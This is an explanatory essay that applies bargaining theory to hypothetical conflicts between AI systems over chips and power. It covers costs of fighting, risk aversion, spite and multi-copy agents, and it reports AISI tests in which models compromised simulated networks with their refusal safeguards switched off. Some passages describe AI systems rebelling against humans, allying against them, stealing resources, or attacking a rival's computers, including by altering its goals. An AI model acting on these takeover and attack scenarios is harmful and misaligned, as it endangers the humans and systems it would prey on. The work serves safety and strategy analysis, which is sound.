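# How costly conflict between AI systems would be, and how the cost affects their incentive to settle

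## Why the cost of fighting gives rivals a reason to settle

Two AI systems with different goals may want the same computer chips, electric power and raw materials. They can divide these resources by agreement, or one can try to take them by force, for instance by breaking into the other's computers or damaging its data centers. Economists and political scientists study such choices with bargaining theory, the part of game theory about how parties divide something they each want. Its main result on armed conflict is that some division normally exists that both sides prefer to a fight, because fighting uses up or destroys things they could have shared. The more a fight would use up or destroy, the more they gain by agreeing on such a division.

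The rivals considered here are digital agents, AI systems that pursue their own goals. They run as software, so they or their operators can copy them and move them between machines. Such agents may compete even if their goals aren't hostile. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a study of bargaining between humans and AI, notes that almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more resources. But the agents' interests probably won't be completely opposed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes most real interactions as mixed, with aims that partly conflict and partly align. For example, two agents competing for a warehouse of chips would both lose if fighting destroyed the chips.

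Companies in a dispute over a data center can go to court, and the state can enforce the ruling. AI systems may have no such authority above them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) calls this condition between humans and AI "statelessness". Political scientists call it anarchy, and they developed their theory of war for states in that condition.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) counts any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources as bargaining, including algorithmic trading, lawsuits and diplomacy. According to Mohseni, the parties don't even need to talk, as long as what one does affects the other.

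### Fearon's model

The standard version of the theory comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the fact that wars are costly and yet keep happening. Whatever division a war ends in, the two sides could have agreed to it beforehand and avoided the cost of fighting. Fearon therefore asked what prevents rational leaders from reaching such an agreement, rather than what makes war attractive to them.

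In the model, sides A and B dispute a stake worth 1. In a settlement, they agree to divide the stake without fighting, and A gets a share x while B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole stake with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A c_A and costs B c_B, whoever wins. Both costs are positive and measured as shares of the stake. Suppose both sides are risk-neutral, so each is indifferent between half the stake for certain and a coin toss for all of it.

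A's expected value from fighting is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A,

and A prefers any settlement with x > p − c_A. For B, fighting has an expected value of 1 − p − c_B, so B prefers any settlement in which 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B. Rearranged, that condition is x < p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to a fight whenever

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is (p + c_B) − (p − c_A) = c_A + c_B, which is the total cost of fighting, C. A's chance of winning determines where the range lies, and the costs determine how wide it is. (A share cannot fall below 0 or exceed 1, so when one side is almost sure to win, part of the range may fall off the end.)

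Take a stake of 100 and p = 0.6:

| Cost to A | Cost to B | A's value from fighting | B's value from fighting | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 30 | between 50 and 70 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 59 | 39 | between 59 and 61 | 2 |
| 1 | 19 | 59 | 21 | between 59 and 79 | 20 |

The unequal costs in the last row move the range in A's favor, although A is no more likely to win than before. Which point in the range the sides choose depends on how they bargain. If A can make a single final demand, it does best to ask for just under p + c_B, and B accepts. John Nash's bargaining solution, which Mohseni uses in a weighted form, is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. With equal weights and risk-neutral sides, that is the middle of the range, x = p + (c_B − c_A)/2. A would get 60 in each of the first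 two cases and 69 in the last, so having a lower cost of fighting than B improves A's deal even if they never fight.

Fearon measured the costs of fighting relative to the size of the prize, so C can fall as the prize grows, even if weapons and defenses stay the same. Losing hardware worth 10 is a tenth of a stake of 100 but a hundredth of a stake of 1,000. Mohseni applies the same measure to an AI in conflict with humans, treating the damage humans can do as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. A fixed amount of damage is a smaller fraction as the AI becomes more capable. Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that humans' capacity for damage fails to keep up with the AI's growing capability. If two AI systems improve together, their capacity to damage each other might well keep up, and then C need not shrink.

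The result also assumes that there is one true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it exactly, and that the stake can be divided. The second assumption is easily met for most of what digital agents would dispute, since chips, hours of computing and megawatts all come in small units.

The assumption about risk is less secure. Risk aversion, meaning a preference for a sure share over a gamble with the same average, widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose that both sides value a share x at √x, that p is still 0.6, and that fighting costs nothing. A then accepts anything above 36 out of 100, because √0.36 = 0.6, and B accepts anything above 16, so both prefer any share for A between 36 and 84 to fighting. A taste for gambling has the opposite effect. If both sides value a share x at x², then even with a cost of 0.1 to each on that scale,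 A needs about 71 and B about 55, so no simple division can satisfy both. Fearon thought such tastes rare among heads of state, who normally want to keep their territory and power. But an AI system's attitude to risk would come from its training, and there is no general reason to expect caution.

If the prize can't be divided, or the sides like gambling, they can draw lots for it instead. Fearon mentions Mafia families that drew lots for construction contracts to avoid a costly internal war. If the lottery gives A and B the same odds of winning as a war would, A's expected value is p and B's is 1 − p, so each is better off than in a war by the cost it avoids. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) therefore argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. Both sides prefer the lottery to war, and the difficulty is getting the loser to hand over the prize after the draw.

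### When fighting destroys part of the stake

Powell modeled the cost of war slightly differently, in a way that suits disputes over hardware. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the stake, and the winner takes what remains. A's expected value from fighting is p(1 − d), and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d).

A accepts any share above p(1 − d). B accepts a settlement if what it keeps, 1 − x, exceeds (1 − p)(1 − d). The largest share that A can get without driving B to fight is therefore

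1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) = p + d − pd = p(1 − d) + d.

The range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d, so its width is d. If the stake is 100, p is 0.6 and war destroys a fifth of the stake, A's share can be anywhere from 48 to 68.

Powell used this version to show who benefits from avoiding war. Suppose B offers A p(1 − d), which is exactly what fighting is worth to A. B then keeps 1 − p(1 − d), which exceeds its own value from fighting by d, the full amount that war would have destroyed. In the example, B concedes 48 and keeps 52, compared with the 32 it would get from fighting.

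The two versions agree if c_A = pd and c_B = (1 − p)d, which makes C equal to d. The side more likely to win bears more of the cost, because the destruction shrinks a stake that it is more likely to get. A real conflict would probably both destroy part of the stake and use up resources in the fighting. If it destroys a fraction d of the stake and the two sides spend k_A and k_B on fighting, then C = d + k_A + k_B. An attack that captured a data center undamaged would reduce d almost to zero, so C would be roughly k_A + k_B.

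In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Powell's version to AI. The manuscript gives the range of possible bargains as p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d), but the upper figure is a slip. It is the smallest share B would accept, so the largest share A can get is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). In one of Goldstein's examples, the sides have equal chances of winning and war destroys 20 percent of the resources. The printed formula then gives a single point, 0.4, while the correct range is 0.4 to 0.6. The slip does not affect the paper's main claim about the model, that a bargain exists that is better than war for both sides.

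### Why cheap fighting alone does not cause war

In the basic model, rivals do not fight more when fighting costs less. There is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting whenever C is greater than zero, whether it is 2 or 20. The range shrinks to the single point x = p only when C is exactly zero, and at that point both sides are indifferent between settling and fighting.

Lower costs change which divisions can last. Suppose that A holds 55 of the 100 units and that its probability p of winning a war is 0.6. If fighting costs each side 10, A expects 50 from a war and leaves the division as it is. If fighting costs each side 1, A expects 59 and would rather attack than stay at 55. B can then fight, which is worth 39 to it, or raise A's share to 59 and keep 41. B concedes, so the fall in costs moves four units from B to A without a war.

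Powell proved that this holds however large the concession has to be. If A had held only 10 units at the start, B would still have done better by giving up 49 than by fighting. Fearon makes the same point in reply to the common explanation that wars happen when each side expects to gain more than it loses. In that explanation, the only alternative to war is the existing division, but the sides could also agree on a different one.

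Powell found the implication hard to reconcile with some actual wars. In 1939 the British government became less willing to grant what Hitler wanted as it grew surer of what that was. If ignorance of the other side's aims were the only obstacle to a deal, Britain should have become more willing to settle. Powell kept the idea of a bargaining range and looked for reasons why the two sides could not rely on a deal within it.

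For rational sides that know each other's strength and costs and can enforce what they agree, then, any positive cost leaves a settlement that both prefer. Cheap fighting becomes dangerous when something else stands in the way of that settlement. There are three main obstacles:

- Private information: one side knows something about its own strength or costs that the other does not, and it may gain by bluffing, so the two cannot tell which divisions lie in the range.
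- Commitment problems: a deal that both prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it, for example through a surprise attack or after growing stronger.
- The expense of the deal itself: in one of Powell's cases, arming forever to deter a rival costs more than a single attempt to eliminate it.

The size of C matters a great deal once any of these is present. Fearon suggested that problems of information and of dividing the stake become harder to solve as the range narrows. If settling saves the two sides 20, they can still settle despite a misjudgment or monitoring expense that would use up a saving of 2.

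### Applications to AI

In the journal *AI and Society*, Goldstein (2025) considers war between humanity and AI systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. The AI systems might act as one system, as a swarm of copies or as a coalition. Goldstein accepts that the bargaining model creates a presumption in favor of peace, but argues that the conditions for peace are unlikely to hold. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the sides may disagree about who would win. Those capabilities may also grow so fast that humans cannot trust a deal to last. And AI systems may lack the territory, cities and civilians that human enemies have used to set tacit limits on war.

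Goldstein leaves out systems far stronger than humans because conflict costs the stronger side less as the gap in power grows. He compares the case to people stepping on anthills, which he says bargaining models do not describe. The algebra supports a narrower claim, that the weaker side can keep very little in a settlement when victory would cost the stronger side very little. If A is certain to win, p = 1 and A accepts only shares above 1 − c_A. A range of possible settlements still exists, but B can get at most c_A. If victory would cost A a thousandth of the stake, B can keep at most a thousandth.

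Mohseni finds a similar limit for humans facing an AI that neither needs them nor cares about them. The AI will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if doing so takes a smaller share of its potential output than conflict would. Peace between very unequal parties can therefore be efficient and acceptable to both, yet leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* offers other reasons for restraint, arguing that even a stronger, acquisitive AI may prefer trade to theft, in part because humans can move between rival AIs.

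The series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines conflict among artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities. (Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's analysis to a separate case, states that compete to build such systems.) The series' post on the causes of conflict, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adopts Fearon's puzzle and most of his answers. It treats the agents as maximizers of expected utility and defines costly conflict as an outcome to which all the agents involved prefer some other outcome. Clifton and colleagues see some grounds for optimism, since an AI might prove its commitments by letting a rival inspect a copy of it.

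Clifton and colleagues also consider agents for which fighting has no cost. A purely spiteful agent, for instance, acts as if its goal were to minimize what its rival gets. The bargaining range can then disappear, because C is no longer positive. They think these extremes are unlikely, but milder spite still narrows the range, because the agent counts its rival's losses as partial compensation for its own.

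Their main addition to Fearon's list is miscoordination. The range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting contains many divisions, and the model does not determine which one they will pick. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* isolates this problem by assuming that two AIs have no private information in Fearon's sense and can make fully credible commitments. Each must still choose its commitment before it knows the other's. If one commits to demanding 50 percent of a resource and the other 70 percent, the demands cannot both be met, and the two may end up in a fight that neither wanted. Full information about strength and costs, together with enforceable deals, therefore guarantees that a settlement better than fighting exists, but not that the sides will converge on one.

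In the simplest case of this kind of failure, two risk-neutral sides each demand, at the same time, a share of C, the cost of fighting that peace would save. What each side can gain by demanding more and what it loses if the demands clash are both proportional to C. Halving C therefore halves the damage from a clash but does not change its probability.

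## Which losses a digital agent would count

Goldstein lists the costs of wars involving humans as casualties, destroyed infrastructure and military spending that could have gone to civilian goods. A digital agent has no citizens to lose, and it can survive the loss of the machine it runs on. It would still lose hardware, working time and opportunities in a fight. How much those losses matter to it depends on its goals and its attitude to risk, so two agents could suffer the same losses and assign very different values to C.

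### Machines, copies and backups

Unlike a soldier who is killed, a digital agent with a backup can restart on another machine. If one machine is destroyed, the agent loses the hardware and the work done since the last backup. For an agent running on 10,000 similar machines, that hardware is a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

Backups preserve a digital agent's software but not its capacity to run that software. If the agent has 10,000 machines and a rival destroys 5,000, it loses half its computing power however many backups it has. The loss per machine also rises with the number destroyed, because replacements are harder to find in bulk. The agent might replace one machine from a store of spares, but replacing 5,000 would require scarce advanced chips, and if the power supply is gone too, the new chips won't run until someone restores power.

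Losing a machine to capture can be worse for a digital agent than having it destroyed, because the machine may contain a working copy of the agent. Clifton describes agents with a weakness so serious that full disclosure would put them at a decisive disadvantage. A rival could run a captured copy thousands of times to look for such a weakness. States also lose secrets when an enemy captures officers or codebooks, but each capture exposes only part of what the state knows.

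### Capture and destruction

An attacker that captures chips intact adds little to C, because one of the two sides still uses them. If it wrecks the chips, C rises because it has destroyed part of what it wanted. In the earlier example, with a stake of 100, p = 0.6 and a cost of 1 to each side, the bargaining range runs from 59 to 61. If the fight also wrecks half the stake, C rises from 2 to 52 and the range runs from 29 to 81.

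*Political Bias and War*, by the economists Jackson and Morelli, models the two results separately. War costs each country a fraction of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction of the loser's. If neither side can pay the other for peace, whether a country wants to fight depends on the ratio of these fractions, not their absolute size. By this measure, an attack that captures half of a rival's hardware and destroys a twentieth of each side's is as tempting as one that captures a tenth and destroys a hundredth. The evidence on hacking and physical strikes in later sections suggests which ratios are realistic.

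The defender can also wreck its own hardware before the attacker gets it. Erasing the disks wouldn't be enough, because the chips would still work. Suppose B arranges to ruin half the stake if it is defeated, and there are no other losses. A's expected value from fighting falls from 60 to 30. B's stays at 40, because B would have lost the hardware anyway. Before, the only possible settlement gave A 60. Now A's share can be anywhere from 30 to 60, and every new division is better for B. But A may doubt the threat, since B gains nothing by carrying it out after a defeat. B could make the threat more believable by automating it.

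### Diverted computing power, delay and lost trade

A digital agent can attack and defend with the same chips that do its other work, then return them to that work afterwards, whereas states fight with weapons that have few other uses and pay for them over many years. If a fight occupies a fifth of the agent's computing power for a week, the agent loses about 0.4 percent of a year's output. C includes only what a settlement would save, so it excludes computing power that the agent keeps for defense even in peacetime.

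Delay could be a larger loss than the diverted chips, although a fight that lasts only an hour would cause almost no delay. Suppose an agent is doubling its hardware every year and a fight stops this growth for a month. From then on, it has about 6 percent less hardware than it would have had. If growth eventually reaches a limit, such as the available land or energy, the agent gets there a month late, which a patient agent might barely mind. An agent with a deadline, or in a race with a third agent, would mind a great deal.

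Lost trade adds to C. If each side would gain 5 units from trade under continued peace, the prospect of losing it widens the bargaining range by 10 units. Digital agents could trade computing time, data or specialized skills. But software is easy to copy, so an agent that has obtained a rival's skill once may not need the rival again. An agent that seizes chips can also run its own copies on them immediately, whereas a state that conquers a region usually depends on the people who live there. Trade between digital agents might therefore restrain them less than trade restrains states. Trade with the humans who supply chips and electricity may restrain them more, as long as the agents cannot produce these themselves.

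### Weakness toward third parties

The winner of a fight may be too weak afterwards to keep what it has won. Suppose a fight over 100 units destroys 10, and the winner then has a 20 percent chance of losing the other 90 to a third agent or to humans. The two rivals can expect to keep only 72 units between them. If a settlement would have left them safe from the third party, C is 28 rather than 10, because it includes the 18 units they can expect to lose to that party as well as the 10 destroyed.

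Winning a war can leave a state vulnerable to a third party. AI systems face the same danger, though for them the third party may be humanity as a whole. According to *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on a world with several superintelligent AI systems, humans might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. If humans could tip the balance against a weakened winner, the AI systems would have a reason not to fight each other.

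That reason also favors an agreement between the AI systems at human expense. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they talk to each other far more often and easily. Each learns of the tribe's offers and can make a better one, so they end up dividing the territory. This is an analogy without a model or data, and its conclusion depends on humans being slower negotiators who cannot verify what the AI systems tell them. If it is right, fear of third parties raises C and makes peace between the AI systems more likely, but the humans who cause that fear may get none of the benefit.

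### Attitude to risk as a cost

Risk aversion widens the bargaining range even if a fight damages nothing, so it works like an extra cost of fighting. Suppose two agents have an even chance of winning the whole stake, no hardware is at risk, and each values a share x at √x. The value of fighting is then

½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = ½.

A guaranteed quarter of the stake is worth as much to each agent as fighting, because √¼ = ½. Fighting wins each agent half the stake on average, so its effective cost to each is 0.25. Their combined cost, C, is 0.5 even though nothing has been destroyed, and both prefer settling to fighting whenever each would get more than a quarter.

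An agent with linear utility, which values a share x at x, would need half the stake for certain, so its effective cost is zero. An agent that values a share at x² would need 0.71 for certain, because 0.71² is about a half. Its effective cost is −0.21, so it prefers the gamble to an even split. No division satisfies two such agents. If A has this utility but B has the square-root utility, A needs 0.71 and B needs 0.25, so a settlement is narrowly possible because the total is 0.96 of the stake.

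*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of lecture notes in mathematics, plots the same effect when fighting also does damage. Each side values a share x at x to the power ρ, the first side wins with probability 0.4, and fighting costs each side 0.2 on its own scale of value. For a stake of 100, the formulas in the notes give these ranges:

| ρ | Attitude to risk | Shares for the first side that both prefer to fighting |
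|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | averse | 4 to 84 |
| 1 | neutral | 20 to 60 |
| 1.5 | mildly risk-seeking | 34 to 46 |
| 2 | strongly risk-seeking | none |

A mild taste for gambling thus leaves some room for a deal, but much less.

Risk aversion deters an agent most when the outcome is uncertain, and it does little to deter even a very cautious agent that is nearly sure to win. With square-root utility and no damage, the effective cost is p − p², where p is the agent's chance of winning. This cost is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 when the agent has a 90 percent chance of winning and less than 0.01 when it has a 99 percent chance.

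Caution also weakens an agent's position in bargaining. If A has square-root utility and B is risk-neutral, A accepts anything above 25 and B anything above 50. Any deal both accept gives A between 25 and 50, so A never gets more than half even though it is as strong as B. An agent that wanted good terms would have reason to hide its caution, and a developer who wanted its system to win disputes might train the caution out.

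The idea of deliberately making AI systems cautious is more than a decade old. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that whether an AI attacks depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. One proposal was to build systems whose demand for resources humans could easily satisfy. Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* applied the same reasoning to attitudes to risk.

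*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops the proposal in detail, for AI systems that might rebel against humans. It recommends the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. With α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, an agent prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe. It would also prefer a guaranteed $70 to that chance of controlling the universe. Two such agents would have very little to gain from fighting each other.

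The same paper shows why an agent's behavior in small disputes may be a poor guide to its behavior in large ones. An agent with α = 0.000001 looks risk-neutral in small gambles. It is almost indifferent, for example, between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001. Yet it too would give up an even chance at everything for what it thought was only a 51 percent chance of a few million dollars.

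A very risk-averse agent would avoid a war with an uncertain outcome, but it might steal small amounts whenever it could do so safely. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that an agent with a much higher α would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.

Peace may also be risky. In the paper's example, an AI wants to make paperclips. If it cooperates, unpredictable events may affect how many paperclips the world eventually makes, and a successful takeover would give it more control over the outcome. In the paper's calculation, this effect is tiny and a slightly larger payment outweighs it. But that result covers payments from humans to an AI. A settlement between two AI systems leaves each with a capable rival, and a cautious agent could consider that riskier than fighting.

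Developers can probably influence an agent's attitude to risk. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small language model that initially chose a safe option called "Cooperate" 2.45 percent of the time. This doesn't show that the model liked risk, since a risk-neutral agent would also gamble if the prize were large enough. Three methods of training it to choose cautiously at low stakes raised that rate to 46, 65 and 67 percent at astronomically high stakes, and other small models showed similar effects. The caution carried over only partly, and the models were making choices in a test, without a real opportunity to seize anything.

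### Spite and unforgivingness

Fearon held that war is always wasteful unless the sides enjoy fighting for its own sake. Clifton and colleagues take a broader version of this exception seriously for AI. They distinguish conflict that is costly by human standards from conflict that is costly by the agents' own. A war that ruins things people value would normally, but not necessarily, be costly to the agents too.

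*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* counts an outcome as conflict if it lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some alternative would make at least one party better off and none worse off. If two agents value each other's losses highly enough, a war between them could lie on the frontier and so not count as conflict, even if it destroyed many data centers.

Besides pure spite, Clifton considers unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival forever than accept any settlement but the one they prefer. If two such agents prefer different settlements, they behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

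Clifton regards pure spite and pure unforgivingness as unlikely extremes of a spectrum, but milder forms still narrow the bargaining range. For spite, a small extension of Fearon's model shows by how much. Suppose A wants to maximize its own payoff minus s times B's payoff, where s measures its spite. A prefers a settlement to fighting if

x − s(1 − x) > (p − c_A) − s(1 − p − c_B),

which rearranges to

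x > p − (c_A − s·c_B)/(1 + s).

A's effective cost of fighting is therefore (c_A − s·c_B)/(1 + s). It falls as s rises and becomes negative if A cares enough about B's losses. If B isn't spiteful, the bargaining range is still C/(1 + s) wide. If both are equally spiteful, it is C(1 − s)/(1 + s) wide. When fighting costs each side 10 out of 100 and s is 0.5, one spiteful agent narrows the range from 20 to about 13, and two narrow it to about 7. At s = 1, two spiteful agents have no bargaining range, because each cares only about the difference between its payoff and its rival's.

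Training could produce something close to that. Clifton notes that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by giving up some of its own score to reduce an opponent's. Biologists have proposed a similar explanation for how spite evolves. A reward equal to an agent's score minus its opponent's corresponds exactly to s = 1. Training on human preferences could also have this effect, because an AI might learn the biases that make people more aggressive than they would want to be on reflection. Clifton proposes finding and removing the training environments that reward such preferences, which may be hard if harming opponents helps an agent compete.

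### When one agent is really several

The analysis so far treats each side as a single decision-maker with one set of gains and losses. Fearon made the same assumption, but noted that leaders may order wars while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He considered this very important in practice.

An AI system may be similarly divided into many running copies, or into specialized programs that control different resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes two extremes, in which copies either care as much about resources that go to other copies as about their own, or don't care about the others at all. In its example, 10 cents a day is enough to keep a risk-averse copy from rebelling. If a million copies care about each other equally, a single payment of 10 cents a day satisfies all of them. If they care only about themselves, the payments total $100,000 a day. A copy that doesn't care about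 the others also won't count their deletion as a loss from fighting.

Jackson and Morelli show that such divisions can cause war even if both sides know each other's strength and can enforce any agreement. They measure a decision-maker's bias as its share of the gains from war divided by its share of the losses. Suppose two AI systems have 100 units each and equal chances of winning. The winner takes 30 units from the loser, and the fighting destroys 2 units on each side. Each system as a whole would lose an average of 2 units by going to war.

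Now suppose that one program decides whether the first system attacks. The program holds 20 percent of the system's resources but would get 40 percent of anything the system captures, so its bias is 2. Its expected gain from war is 0.4 × 15 = 6 and its expected loss is 0.2 × (15 + 2) = 3.4, so it wants to attack. To buy peace, the second system would have to pay the first 6.5 units, of which the program would get 2.6. Even a bribe that went entirely to the program would have to be 2.6 units. Avoiding war is worth only 2 units to the second system, so no payment can prevent the war.

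The result changes if fighting costs more. When the fight costs each system 5 units, the second system is willing to give up 5, which is just enough for a settlement. Above 15 units, the program no longer has an incentive to attack. Any positive cost of fighting leaves room for a settlement between undivided, risk-neutral sides. Between divided systems, the cost has to reach a certain level first, so a low cost of fighting is more dangerous for them.

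Bias can also make a decision-maker more reluctant to fight. Jackson and Morelli mention politicians who would lose office after a defeat and so give extra weight to the losses from war. A central program that expected the victor to delete it might be cautious for the same reason.

But a side may deliberately choose a biased decision-maker. In Jackson and Morelli's model, an aggressive leader can extract payments from the other country, and when such payments are possible, at least one of the two countries chooses a biased leader. War can result if the countries are also uncertain about each other's wealth and power when they choose. A developer who lets an aggressive program do the bargaining would take the same risk.

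## Cyberattacks that take or disable a rival's computers

A digital agent can attack a rival's computers over a network, getting in through a weakness such as a software flaw or a stolen password. It can then take the machines over, delete or alter their software, or shut off their power and cooling. This choice determines how much of the contested hardware the two sides lose in total.

### Takeover, deletion and shutdown

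To take over a machine, an attacker uses computing time to find a way in, then locks the owner out and runs its own software there. The victim loses the machine, but the attacker gains the use of it, so little of the loss counts toward C. The time the machine stands idle does count. If the contested machines have a useful life of four years and the attacker needs three days to wipe and check them before using them, the delay wastes about 0.2 percent of their value.

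An attacker that breaks into a rival's computers can still lose them, because whoever runs the data center controls the building and can unplug the network or switch off the power. To keep the machines for long, the attacker must win over the staff, control the site, or stay hidden. Staying hidden limits how much computing power it can take, because the owner will notice if the machines stop doing their usual work.

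Deleting a rival's software takes about as much effort as taking over its computers, since breaking in is the hard part of both. The hardware survives, and the attacker gains nothing directly. An agent with backups elsewhere loses only the work done since its last backup and the time it needs to restore its systems. If all its backups are on the attacked network, the agent could lose every copy of itself.

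Altered software can be harder to recover from than deleted software. A victim that finds one changed file cannot be sure it has found them all, and every backup made since the break-in may contain the changes. If the attacker got in 60 days ago, the newest backup the victim can trust is 60 days old, however often it makes backups. An attacker could also alter the victim's goals, and the victim might then see no reason to undo the change.

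An attack on power or cooling stops all the machines in a building, including those the attacker could not break into. Neither side can use them until someone restores the power or cooling. Most chips shut themselves down before they overheat, so the main loss is time. A month's outage takes up about 2 percent of a chip's four-year life, ten times as much as the three idle days after a takeover. If the attack also damages electrical equipment, repairs could take longer.

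AI models can already carry out parts of such an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to break it, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries.

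### How cheap breaking in has become

In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest test of this kind, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
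|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak point planted for models to find. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The two Astra models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its test networks before. A model had first completed The Last Ones, a simulation of a small and weakly defended network, only in April. AISI reported at the time that this model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

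Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials but in effect started with a foothold inside the network. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which leaves an attacker less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

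A rival AI would defend itself much more actively. It could watch for unusual activity, cut off infected machines, change passwords during the attack, set up decoys or strike back. Zero Energy provides no evidence on how GPT-6.2 Astra would do against these defenses. AISI also didn't measure whether the model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage. AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that begin with a foothold. It also regards the results as a minimum, because a model that passes a test may be capable of more.

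The test is still informative about the price of an attack. Suppose two agents dispute hardware worth $10 million. A $168 break-in would cost less than 0.002 percent of that. If active defenders stopped all but one attempt in a thousand, the attacker would spend about $168,000 per success, which is still under 2 percent. The lack of active defenders in the test therefore matters less for estimating the attacker's spending than for estimating its chance of winning. A change in that chance shifts the range of settlements both sides would accept but doesn't widen it.

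Prices per attempt can mislead when most attempts fail. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt on its test networks with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attempt with DeepSeek costs about a seventieth as much as one with Opus, so DeepSeek is cheaper per success only if it succeeds more than a seventieth as often. Even Opus 4.6 completed an average of only 16 of the 32 steps in the April results for The Last Ones.

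Real systems have also proved harder to break than simulated ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security company Irregular ran on actual software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the challenges that Irregular rated Easy, 30 percent of the Medium ones and 39 percent of the Hard ones, but none of those rated Elite. The ratings are only a rough guide, since the model did better on Hard than on Medium. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14, 15 and 17 percent on the same three levels. An agent protecting the machines it runs on would have strong reason to make them as hard to break into as the Elite targets.

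Attacks by AI have already happened outside tests. A report by the consulting firm Booz Allen cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The firm regards the breach as the first real-world attack in which a model carried out every stage (The Next Web, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*).

### Finding flaws first, or proving there are none

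The skills that let a model break into software also let it find and repair the same flaws before an attacker uses them. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that security researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models. Five days after the release, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

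The people who found the flaws in PHP reported them to its developers. An agent at war might not get such reports, because a hostile agent would keep a flaw secret until it attacked. Its rival would have to find the flaw independently, and publishing the fix would show other attackers where to look on machines that still ran the old version.

A simple calculation shows how thorough the search has to be. Suppose a system has n serious flaws, the defender finds and fixes each with probability q, and the attacker finds each with probability a, all independently. The attacker has at least one usable flaw with probability

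1 − (1 − a(1 − q))ⁿ.

With 50 flaws and a = 0.5, the attacker still has a 92 percent chance of getting in if the defender fixes 90 percent of the flaws, and a 22 percent chance if the defender fixes 99 percent. In practice, two agents that use similar models would probably find many of the same flaws, so the defender would more often have already fixed the flaws the attacker finds.

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws at once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defenses are no longer enough. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source software libraries, and a separate program checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

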